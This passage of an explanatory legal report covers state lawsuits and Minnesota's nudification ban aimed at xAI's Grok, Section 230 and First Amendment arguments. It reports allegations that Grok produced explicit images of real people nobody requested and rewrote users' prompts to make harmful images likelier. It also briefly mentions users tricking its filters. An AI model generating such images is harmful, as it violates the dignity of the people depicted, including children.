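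The companies will probably struggle to show that the court lacks jurisdiction over them. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), Ford argued that Montana's courts could not hear a case about a car that the company had designed, built and first sold in other states. The US Supreme Court disagreed because Ford did extensive business in Montana, including selling the same model there. X and xAI likewise offer accounts and subscriptions to New Mexicans, and the state's claims concern those services.

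Musk has a much stronger objection. A court has to consider each defendant's own links to the state, and a company's customers there do not automatically count as links for its chief executive. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court made two journalists in Florida defend a libel case in California because they had written about an actress who lived and worked there and knew she would be harmed there. Musk, by contrast, addressed his posts about Grok to the whole world.

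In his earlier lawsuit against Meta, Torrez also sued its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Attorney General Sues Meta and Zuckerberg Over Child Safety* quotes Torrez as saying that Zuckerberg and other executives knew of "the serious harm their products can pose to young users". In May 2024 the judge declined to exercise jurisdiction over Zuckerberg as an individual and dismissed him from the case, but let the claims against Meta proceed. Torrez's argument that Musk and the companies acted as one business may be partly an attempt to avoid the same outcome by having the court treat the companies' dealings in New Mexico as Musk's own.

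### The $375 million verdict against Meta

The case against Meta began with an undercover operation. In 2023, state investigators created a social media profile for a fictitious teenage girl, according to Fortune (2026). Torrez sued that December, accusing Meta of telling the public its platforms were safe while knowing they facilitated the sexual exploitation of children. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury deliberated for less than a day. *Attorney General Raúl Torrez on What's Next in New Mexico's Case* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 the jury found 75,000 willful violations of the Unfair Practices Act and awarded the maximum of $5,000 for each.

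The Meta case helps Torrez against xAI in several ways. It shows that a claim under the Act can succeed against a free service such as Facebook or Instagram, even though the Act requires a connection with a sale. Whether a free service can be liable is still an open question in Arizona. The jurors also found far more violations than Meta could plausibly have made public statements about safety, so they presumably counted something closer to the number of people affected. The court had also rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in 2024. Torrez had argued that Meta itself made the design choices that Axios (2025) describes, such as not verifying ages, so they were not other people's content.

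The jury's verdict in the Meta case does not bind another jury or judge, however. The state had the results of its own undercover work in that case, but against xAI it has so far relied more on screenshots and other people's research. The Meta case took 27 months to reach a verdict, and at that pace a jury would decide the Grok case in early 2029.

The penalties left open whether Meta had to change its products. A judge was to consider child safety orders in a separate trial without a jury, which was still to come on 30 April, according to Clough (2026) in *New Mexico AG Calls Meta Threat To Leave State 'PR Stunt'*. Meta warned that it might cut off New Mexico entirely if it could not reach a workable solution with Torrez. He replied that the company had redesigned its products before, even for dictators, when it wanted to stay in a market.

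New Mexico later took Meta to trial over Facebook's privacy practices, including those that let the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvest the data of 87 million users. Law360's *NM Again Hauls Meta To Trial, This Time Over Privacy* describes this as the state's third trial against the company in seven months. xAI therefore cannot assume that Torrez is suing only to get a settlement.

### What New Mexico wants from the court

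Torrez wants a permanent ban on the practices, penalties of $5,000 for each willful violation, the surrender of profits, and measures to end the alleged public nuisance. He has also asked for a jury trial.

As in Virginia, the size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If "dozens" of images means 50 and the court counts each one, the maximum is $250,000. If New Mexicans use X at the national rate, about 650,000 of the state's roughly 2.1 million people have accounts. Counting each account holder as a misled consumer would raise the maximum to $3.25 billion. The Meta verdict lies between these figures and gives both sides a starting point for settlement talks.

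The profits are likely to be small by comparison. New Mexico has about 0.6% of the US population, and the state would have to separate what xAI earned there through the alleged conduct from what it earned from ordinary subscriptions.

The nuisance claim could change Grok more than any payment would, because a judge who found a public nuisance could order the companies to end it, for example by adding filters, checking ages or removing existing pictures. Courts disagree about whether nuisance law, which traditionally covered problems such as blocked roads and polluted water, should apply to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. xAI cannot make that argument as easily, because Grok runs on the companies' own systems and they can change it.

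xAI could respond to an order as Meta threatened to, by withdrawing from the state. It would not have to go that far, since it could switch off Grok's image editing in New Mexico and keep its other customers there. That would stop New Mexicans from using the tool, but a user in Texas could still alter a photograph of a child in Santa Fe. An effective order would have to protect people in the pictures wherever the user was, and xAI would probably object that New Mexico was regulating its business in other states.

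### The defendants' response

Musk, xAI and SpaceX had not commented by the time of the first reports on New Mexico's suit, and Bot Mutiny found no formal answer from any defendant by 3 December. xAI will probably blame users, as it did when Virginia and Oregon sued. That defense does not address Torrez's allegation that Grok produced explicit images nobody had asked for. To answer that allegation, the companies will have to explain how Grok turned users' requests into pictures.

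## Minnesota's ban on nudification and xAI's challenge to it

The states that sued xAI over Grok's images have to rely on laws written for other purposes, but Minnesota passed a law that targets the software itself. House File 1606, which Governor Tim Walz signed on 7 May 2026, bars companies from supplying tools that turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a realistic intimate one. The state does not have to show that a company deceived anyone, knew about a picture or meant any harm. xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. A federal judge twice refused to block enforcement, but an appeals court blocked it on 2 October without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

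### What House File 1606 forbids

At a committee hearing in February, three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they knew and trusted had used software to make sexual images of them. Jessica Guistolise said he had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and made such images of more than 80 other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office recounts their testimony in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Legislators also received CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images on X. The two chambers passed the bill by a combined 197 votes to 1, according to the office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

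The law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not let a user nudify a picture with the service, or nudify one for the user. The law also bans anyone, owner or not, from advertising or promoting a service that nudifies pictures.

A service "nudifies" a picture or video if the result meets two conditions:

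- it shows an "intimate part" that an original, unaltered picture of an identifiable person did not show;
- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault statute. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, the term covers a person's breast, buttocks, inner thigh and groin as well as the genital area. The assault statute uses this list to define where touching someone without consent can be a crime, so it includes body parts that people show at the beach. This makes Minnesota's ban much broader than Arizona's law on intimate images, which requires nudity and an intent to harm.

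| What a user has Grok make from a photograph of a clothed adult | Arizona's intimate-image law | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|
| The person in an ordinary bikini | Usually not covered | Probably covered, because the inner thigh shows |
| A realistic nude that the user keeps private | Not covered | Covered |
| A man without his shirt | Not covered | Possibly covered, because "breast" is not limited to women |
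| A realistic nude of the user herself | Not covered | Covered |

The ban would therefore apply to most of the bikini pictures that spread on X around New Year, which other states' laws largely do not cover. It would also apply to some pictures that harm nobody, and xAI's lawsuit focuses on these.

The ban still allows xAI to sell sexual pictures of invented adults, because they show no identifiable person. It also may not cover some pictures of real people. If a user typed only a celebrity's name and Grok generated a nude from what it had learned in training, xAI could argue that Grok had no "original" picture to alter.

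The law exempts services that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment. This protects conventional editing software such as Photoshop, where a person has to do most of the work, whereas Grok needs only a one-sentence prompt. The definition concerns skill in shaping the picture. xAI could perhaps argue that its service "requires" skill once its safeguards are good enough that only a skilled user can get around them, but tricking a filter may not involve that kind of skill.

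### Penalties and private suits

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download, or use". That is 50 times Arizona's maximum per violation and 200 times Virginia's. The wording also settles much of the uncertainty over what counts as one violation, a question that could change the penalty in those states by a factor of thousands. Under the text, the fine applies to uses of the service to nudify a picture, not views of the finished picture. Gizmodo instead describes it as applying every time someone accesses a deepfake, so that a viral picture could be ruinous.

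The total could still rise quickly. In Reuters' first round of tests, Grok produced 45 sexualized images. If all 45 had met Minnesota's definition while the law was in force, the maximum penalty would have been $22.5 million. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits over Grok and other matters, according to the state's brief. At the maximum penalty, $500 million would cover 1,000 violations.

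The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. She does not have to be a customer of X or xAI, so the ban avoids the main difficulty with consumer-protection law. Money from the state's penalties goes into an account for victims of crime, according to *Nudification technology*, a summary for the Minnesota House (Davis and Pampuch, 2026).

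The law gives Minnesota's courts jurisdiction if either party lives in the state. A woman in Minneapolis could therefore try to sue there over a picture that somebody in Texas made. xAI could still object that the Constitution limits a state court's power over out-of-state companies, a limit that a state legislature cannot remove.

The law covers only claims arising on or after 1 August 2026, so it does not apply to the images from last winter. Its value lies in what it makes companies do from that date.

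### xAI's First Amendment argument

xAI filed *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on 27 July in the federal court for Minnesota, naming Attorney General Keith Ellison in his official capacity. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fabricated nudes of others without consent. But it argues that the law "extends far beyond that goal", according to Fortune (2026).

xAI argues that pictures are speech, whether people make them with a camera or with Grok Imagine, so restricting the tool restricts what people can express with it. It cites *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax burdened the press even though it applied to materials rather than articles.

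xAI then argues that the law restricts speech because of its content. A user may ask Grok for softer lighting or a more dramatic landscape, but not for a bare chest. Nobody can tell whether an edit is legal without looking at what the picture shows. Courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to a law of this kind, which means that the state must prove it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. Few laws survive that test.

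xAI says this law would fail because it covers far too much:

- It applies to body parts that people routinely show in public, so a picture can break the law without containing anything most people would call nudity.
- It has no exception for pictures with political, scientific, educational, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value.
- It applies even if the person in the picture consented to it or made it herself.
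- It applies as soon as Grok makes a picture, even if the user never shows it to anyone.
- It makes a company liable regardless of what the company knew or how hard it tried to prevent misuse. There is no "safe harbor", meaning a rule that protects companies acting in good faith.

xAI's examples are mostly satirical. Gizmodo describes one, an AI-generated picture of Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, a former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers. Others put politicians in a reflecting pool and a boxing ring, or turn one into a shirtless strongman. xAI has chosen these well, because courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

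xAI says Minnesota could use narrower laws instead of the ban, including the state's existing statute on sexual deepfakes and the federal Take It Down Act. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said at a hearing in August that the legislature could fix the ban by focusing on consent and distribution. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," he told the judge.

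Because xAI is challenging the law as a whole, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that challenges of this kind are "hard to win". xAI has not said how many lawful pictures the ban would prevent, but it has reported suspending more than 50,000 accounts this year over material involving children.

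### Minnesota's answer

Minnesota replies that it regulates a product feature, not speech. The state notes that xAI calls Grok Imagine a "tool" and describes its output as images "that users create". It argues that a company does not acquire its customers' speech rights by selling them software. The state cites *Green v. Department of Justice*, a 2024 ruling that upheld a federal ban on devices that break digital copyright locks. The judges compared selling those devices to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which has little to do with the expressive act of reading the books.

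xAI's own words are awkward for it here. Saying that users create the images helps it blame "bad actors", but it weakens any claim that xAI is the speaker. The states have a similar problem. Minnesota's lawyers describe users as the creators, while Baltimore calls Grok the creator so that xAI cannot use Section 230 to avoid liability.

Minnesota also denies that xAI can assert its users' rights. It argues that xAI's interests are opposed to theirs, because xAI says it bans people who nudify pictures of others and has sued some of them. This argument is persuasive for users who want to nudify a classmate's picture, but less so for a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician or an adult who wants an altered picture of herself. xAI presumably wants to keep both as customers, and the overbreadth rule exists largely so that someone can raise claims like theirs.

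Minnesota says the law is neutral about content because it targets a harm rather than an idea. The law does not, for example, forbid nudified images of politicians while allowing those of pop stars. If a court agrees, it will apply *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a law must serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The claim of neutrality may be the weakest part of the state's case. The ban allows software that adds a coat to a photograph but may forbid software that removes one, and the only difference is what the resulting picture shows.

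The state's argument is stronger when it explains why other laws are not enough. A removal law requires somebody to find the picture and report it, while a criminal law requires the police to identify a user who is within a court's jurisdiction. More than half of victims do not know who made the pictures of them, according to material that legislators received. Minnesota argues that the injury to a woman's dignity happens when the software makes the picture, so any later remedy comes too late. Its lawyers compare such remedies to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

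Minnesota defends the broad list of body parts with the example of a competitive swimmer. The state says the ban doesn't apply to a photo of a man who chose to appear in a Speedo, but does apply if software puts a fully clothed man in one. This argument fits the complaints of women whom strangers put in bikinis on X, since much of what they objected to was the loss of choice. But the law doesn't mention choice, and it would apply equally if the man had asked for the edit.

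On consent, the state answers that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. That deals with the most obvious case, but a patient who wants to see the likely result of breast surgery, for instance, cannot photograph it in advance.

Minnesota gives two answers on satire that are hard to reconcile. Its lawyers say the ban "fully exempts parody and satire" because a parody is not realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. But they also say that someone who wants an image of a shirtless strongman can make it in Photoshop, which would be unnecessary if the ban exempted satire. Moreover, the law's test is only whether a viewer would believe that the *body part* belongs to the politician, not whether the viewer would believe that the event happened. Nobody would think that Pritzker and Christie had wrestled, but a viewer might still believe that a photorealistic bare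 chest was Pritzker's.

A narrower interpretation could solve some of these problems. The state has suggested that the federal court ask Minnesota's supreme court what "intimate part" means in this law. If that court read the term to exclude men's chests, for instance, several of xAI's best examples would no longer apply.

Even as written, the ban may be easier to defend than some other deepfake laws. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) compared it with California's law on deceptive election material, much of which a court blocked last year. California's law dealt directly with political speech, while Minnesota's mainly covers intimate images. Many applications of Minnesota's ban are also plainly lawful, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity or explicit images of real children.

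### The Justice Department's statement

The US Justice Department filed a *statement of interest* in the case on 18 August, which lets the federal government give its views without becoming a party. The Next Web reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed it. His arguments favored xAI, but he did not ask the judge to grant the company's request for an injunction.

The department said it shared Minnesota's goal but objected to how the state had written its law. It noted that federal law covers only people who act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and applies to images of adults only when they did not consent. House File 1606 has none of these limits. The department gave the example of an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which could be punishable under Minnesota's law even though federal law would not cover it.

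The comparison supports xAI's point that narrower laws are possible, but it does not by itself show that the broader law is unconstitutional, since states often go further than Congress. The department also made an economic argument, citing President Trump's executive orders favoring one national standard for AI instead of "50 discordant state ones". It warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security". This policy argument matters more to whether federal law should override state laws on AI than to whether this law violates the First Amendment.

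### The rulings by Judge Frank

The case went to Donovan Frank, a federal district judge in St. Paul. On 29 July, xAI asked him to stop Ellison from enforcing the law against the company. It sought a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure, and a preliminary injunction, which would last while he decided the case.

A judge considers four things before granting either order: whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a court could not repair later, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and the public interest. Frank based both decisions mainly on the second.

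Frank (2026) refused the restraining order in *Order* on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. He wrote that xAI's delay "suggests that harm is not immediate", because the company had filed its motion nearly three months after Walz signed the bill and only three days before the deadline. He had asked the two sides to agree on a temporary arrangement, but they could not, so he set a hearing for 19 August.

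On 4 September Frank refused the preliminary injunction as well. He wrote that if xAI had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", it would have acted sooner. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", which had passed the law almost unanimously to protect the public from a harm that xAI did not dispute.

Frank had a recent precedent for treating delay so seriously. In February the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, let the state keep enforcing its ban on election deepfakes. A state legislator who challenged that ban had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI waited less than three months, and the law it challenged was not yet in force. But other companies moved faster against Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, also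 passed this year, and sued early enough to get a ruling before 1 August.

Frank was not convinced by xAI's other claims of harm either. The company said it faced ruinous penalties and could lose money and users by changing Grok. He found that it had not shown these losses were likely soon, partly because it had already changed Grok for people in Minnesota (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). This reasoning is open to attack on appeal, because if the law does forbid lawful speech, losing the feature is itself the injury. But the Eighth Circuit ruled this year that even a plaintiff with a good First Amendment claim has to prove irreparable harm separately.

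Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional. He called the issues "complex" and promised to consider them fully when he ruled on the state's motion to dismiss. According to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026), Ellison argues in that motion that xAI cannot sue on its users' behalf and has no relevant speech rights of its own.

### The Eighth Circuit's order

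xAI gave notice of its appeal on the day of Frank's ruling, and asked the Eighth Circuit to block the law in the meantime. It disputed that it had delayed, and said that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people. On Friday 2 October the court granted the injunction, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

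The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It halted enforcement during the appeal but did not strike down the law or reverse Frank's ruling. Appeals courts normally consider the chance of success before granting such an order, so the judges probably thought xAI had a serious case. They may have been persuaded by the First Amendment argument, the size of the penalties or xAI's explanation of its timing, but the order does not show which.

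It is also unclear how far the protection extends. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, although xAI had asked Frank only to stop enforcement against itself. An injunction usually binds only the parties to a case and people acting with them. Ellison is the only defendant, so a woman who found a nudified picture of herself might still be able to sue xAI under the law's separate provision for victims, though she would risk a court later finding the law invalid.

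The appeal was still pending on 5 October, when Bot Mutiny reported that the state would keep defending the law. Federal appeals often take many months, so the injunction was probably still in force in early December, but no later ruling has been confirmed. The Eighth Circuit must decide whether Frank was right to refuse the preliminary injunction. The judges could decide this on delay and harm alone, which would leave the First Amendment dispute to Frank.

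### What xAI changed for users in Minnesota

xAI told the court that it would suspend features in Minnesota because it feared the fines, MPR News (2026) reported. By the time of Frank's September ruling, the company said it had done three things, according to Ticong. It had disabled nudification for users in the state, added restrictions to Grok Imagine that depended on a user's location, and increased its moderation of Minnesotans' image-editing requests by more than 10%.

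These changes are good evidence that xAI can comply with a ban in one state. The law was in force for only two months before the appeals court intervened, and xAI had adjusted Grok well before then. Minnesota's lawyers made the same point, citing a sworn statement by xAI's witness, who described nudification as part of an image-editing feature that the company could disable selectively. No state's letter or lawsuit is known to have led to such a specific change.

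xAI's rules already forbade users to nudify real people, and it says Grok refuses requests for explicit images of them. If these safeguards had worked, xAI should have had little left to disable. It can answer that Minnesota's law covers many milder pictures, and that it had to block harmless edits to be sure of complying. xAI has not said how many of the newly blocked requests were abusive, so the increase in moderation fits either explanation. It is also unclear whether "more than 10%" means that the number of blocked requests rose by over a tenth or that over ten more requests in every hundred are now blocked.

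All of this comes from xAI, which had reasons to emphasize both its efforts and their cost. No journalist or researcher is known to have repeated Reuters' tests from inside Minnesota during those two months. A location-based block also leaves users in other states able to alter photographs of Minnesotans, the same gap that a block in New Mexico would have. Since 2 October xAI has been free to switch the features back on.

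### Laws and bills elsewhere

Arizona's closest equivalent to Minnesota's ban was House Bill 2133, which Governor Hobbs vetoed in June. It would have regulated businesses that publish sexual images rather than those that supply the software to make them. A version of Minnesota's ban would give Mayes a much simpler case, because she would not have to connect a free chatbot to a sale or prove an intent to harm. It would also expose Arizona to the same First Amendment challenge.

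Minnesota was the first state to ban nudification technology outright, but Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of such services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology*. California's section 1708.86, which Bonta cited to xAI, applies only to images that show nudity or a sexual act without consent, so it does not cover xAI's examples of shirtless politicians and self-portraits.

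Minnesota's legislators have also considered punishing users. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a bill posted the day after Walz signed the ban, would make it a crime to nudify a picture of another person. The bill would still let adults alter pictures of themselves, but the state would again have to find each user, which is the difficulty that led it to regulate the software.

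## Section 230, federal law and who counts as the maker of an image

xAI's most powerful defense may be a federal law from 1996. Section 230 protects online services from liability for content that somebody else supplied, and a judge who applied it to Grok could dismiss much of a state's case before trial. Whether it applies depends largely on whether xAI helped make the pictures. No court is known to have decided this for an image generator, though several recent rulings on other AI tools and on product design have gone against the technology companies. The states also face the risk that Washington will limit their power over AI companies.

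### How Section 230 works

New Mexico Courts (2026) set out a widely used test in the state's case against Meta. Section 230 protects a company from a claim only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The company provides or uses an "interactive computer service".
2. The claim treats the company as the "publisher or speaker" of some information.
3. "Another information content provider" supplied that information.

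xAI should have little trouble with the first condition. X is plainly an online service, and Grok's app and website also connect many people to the company's computers.

The publisher condition depends on which duty the company allegedly broke. If a state complains that X failed to check or remove a user's post, the state is treating X as a publisher. A complaint that X lied to customers does not treat it as a publisher, because the duty not to lie also applies to companies that publish nothing.

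The last condition is the hardest for xAI to meet. Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information, so a picture can have more than one maker. xAI loses its protection if it was partly responsible for creating the picture, even if the user was too.

X Corp. may have a better defense than xAI because it could argue that Grok's pictures came from "another" provider, xAI. That argument is awkward because xAI owned X when the pictures appeared, and it would fail if a court accepted New Mexico's claim that the companies acted as one business.

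Section 230 does not restrict the enforcement of federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors could charge xAI under the laws on child sexual abuse material regardless of who counted as the images' maker. They would still have to prove what the company knew. State prosecutors have no such general exception. States can enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but it bars civil or criminal liability under any state or local law that conflicts with it. In 2018 Congress let states prosecute some online sex trafficking despite Section 230, but that change does not cover intimate images. If a court decided that xAI only hosted other people's pictures, the company could use Section 230 as a defense against an Arizona criminal charge as well as a consumer-protection suit.

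### Whether xAI helps to create the pictures

Under the test used by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, a website must contribute "materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct" to count as helping to develop unlawful content (quoted in Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*).

xAI can argue that users are responsible for the illegality. They choose the photograph and ask for the clothes to come off, while Grok offers the same editing tool to someone who wants a brighter sky. xAI took a similar position when it sued Terry Wayne Harwood in July for allegedly misusing Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was at the same time facing suits that argued the opposite. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer whom Fortune (2025) interviewed,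 expected courts to extend Section 230 "as far as possible" to protect platforms. He noted that some had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral".

The plaintiffs can answer that the user typically supplied a lawful photograph of a clothed woman and a few words, and that the image became intimate only when Grok drew her body. Ashley St. Clair makes this argument in her suit against xAI, calling material that Grok generates and publishes "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge.

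The plaintiffs have the stronger argument for most edited photographs, because Grok added the part that makes the picture unlawful. The answer could differ for other uses. This table applies the Ninth Circuit's test to four cases.

| What the user supplies | What Grok adds | Would xAI probably count as a maker? |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a clothed woman and a request to show her nude | The nude body | Yes |
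| A photograph and a request with nothing sexual in it | Sexual content that nobody asked for | Yes, and more clearly |
| A fake nude from another program and a request for softer lighting | A change unrelated to what makes the picture unlawful | Probably not |
| A finished fake nude, posted on X | Nothing | No |

New Mexico alleges that Grok rewrote users' requests in ways that made harmful images more likely. If so, xAI would find it much harder to present Grok as a neutral tool, because Grok would have written part of the request as well as made the image.

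xAI has a more sympathetic case when users deliberately tricked Grok. The internet law scholar Jess Miers told Reason that "it's hard to justify holding companies liable when they've implemented reasonable safeguards" and a user deliberately gets around them. That is a good argument about fairness, but Section 230 doesn't test whether a company's safeguards were reasonable. Reason also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". Even then, xAI could lose its protection, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it.

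### Rulings on other AI tools

The closest ruling so far, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors said that scammers had used Meta's AI advertising tool to write and illustrate Facebook ads for a fraudulent stock scheme. On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026), the judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

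The reasoning also fits Grok closely, with a photograph and a request to undress the person in it taking the place of the scammer's message. Tushnet reports the distinction behind this reasoning: a service may "structure the information provided by users", but it may not "create the information itself" and keep its protection.

Seeborg reached the opposite result the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads, not that its AI had helped make them, and he held that Section 230 barred their claims. The two rulings suggest that a state acting against xAI should focus on how Grok generated a picture rather than on how X's feed spread it.

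*Bouck* is a limited precedent. Seeborg assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and no other judge has to follow his ruling. He also dismissed the case in June on a different ground. The plaintiffs' insistence that Meta had helped make the false ads had turned their case into one about securities fraud, which federal law barred them from bringing under state law.

The states could run into a similar problem if Grok's pictures are xAI's creation, because xAI may then say that they are also its speech and that the First Amendment protects them. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this trade-off but warns that features producing new content risk losing both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the law professor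 Jeff Kosseff says courts have yet to work out whether the speech rights belong to the company, the user or the person who receives the output. He expects a combination, and thinks clear guidance will take "quite a few years".

In *Bouck*, Seeborg also considered what a company knows when software does its checking. Meta said no person had reviewed the ads, a response he called "confounding" because Meta itself had chosen to use software instead. xAI says classifiers check every request and every finished image, so a judge who agreed with Seeborg might not let it claim ignorance in a civil case. Goldman thought the ruling was too superficial on the question of when a machine "knows" something.

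Other judges have avoided the larger questions. In July 2026, the judge in activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google left several novel issues about AI output undecided, according to Claims Journal (2026). In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, which concerned the First Amendment rather than Section 230, the judge was not persuaded, at that early stage, that a Character.AI chatbot's words were speech. Futurism quotes her as saying the companies "fail to articulate" why they would be. Two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson write in *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case. That reluctance would help the states obtain xAI's records, even if xAI could raise the defense again later.

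### Claims about promises and product design

The states may not need to settle who makes Grok's images. They can argue that they are suing over xAI's own statements, or over how it designed Grok, and that neither claim treats the company as a publisher of someone else's content.

Massachusetts won on this argument on 10 April 2026, when its highest court held in *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026) that Section 230 did not bar the state's case against Meta. The attorney general had accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices for designing Instagram to keep children hooked and for misleading the public about safety. PPC Land reports that the deception claim was based on Meta's own speech, and the unfairness claim on features that prolonged use regardless of what people posted. In June, Meta filed the ruling with the US Supreme Court as part of a request for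 more time, so the case may not be over.

Virginia's claim that X misled people with its January announcement fits this reasoning, because X wrote the announcement. A claim based on X's "zero tolerance" rule is weaker, because *Bouck* supports the defense that such a rule binds users rather than the company. The investors in that case argued that Meta had broken its contract because its terms banned scam ads, but Seeborg read the terms as duties for users and only aspirations for Meta. The states would answer that a statement can mislead consumers even if it is not a contract.

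Courts have also accepted design claims in two other state cases. In one, a Minnesota judge let the state's suit against TikTok continue in March 2026 because it concerned "how the app's features are designed to facilitate known harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026).

On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico reached the same conclusion after a full trial. He ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and that Section 230 did not protect the company, because the state's claim concerned the platforms' features rather than third parties' posts. Torrez has sued xAI in the same court, also alleging a public nuisance. Biedscheid also held that Meta was responsible even though other social media companies had contributed to the harm. That reasoning would weaken Musk's complaint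 that other apps can undress people too.

Section 230 can still limit what a judge orders. PBS News reports that Judge Biedscheid required Meta to pay $567 million, show warnings and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, and that Meta said it would appeal. But he tried to avoid remedies for particular features that might conflict with Section 230 or the First Amendment, according to Tech Policy Press. An order about what Grok may generate should be easier to defend than one about what X's users may post.

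However, claims that allege a design flaw do not always succeed. In a case against YouTube and TikTok, parents and a foundation argued that by offering a way to report dangerous videos, the companies had taken on a duty to handle the reports properly. According to King & Spalding, the judge signaled that Section 230 and the First Amendment probably barred many of the claims. She later dismissed the amended complaint in *Order Granting Defendants’ Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. The states' complaint that X ignored requests to remove pictures resembles that case. It is stronger where Grok's own account posted the picture than where a user reposted it.

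### X's challenges to laws on election deepfakes

X has used Section 230 to attack state laws on political deepfakes, with mixed results. Minnesota makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election, knowing it is fake and intending to hurt a candidate or influence the result. X sued in 2025, and the court let its Section 230 claim go ahead while putting its constitutional claims on hold, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

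Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's Section 230 claim on 2 December 2025, according to FindLaw. She found that X lacked *standing*, the right to bring the claim, because it had not shown that it was likely to break the Minnesota law. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her conclusion that X was "agnostic" about why users shared deepfakes. She did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the law, so the ruling gives the states little help against xAI, which can easily show that it is at risk when a state has already sued it.

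X did better in California, where a law required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Judge John Mendez ruled for X and other challengers on 5 August 2025. He based the decision on Section 230 and said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The judge's description does not fit a picture that Grok generated and posted from its own account.

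### Private suits against xAI

People shown in Grok's pictures began suing before any state did, so one of their cases could produce the first ruling on how Section 230 applies to image generators. So far the two sides have mostly argued over where the cases should be heard.

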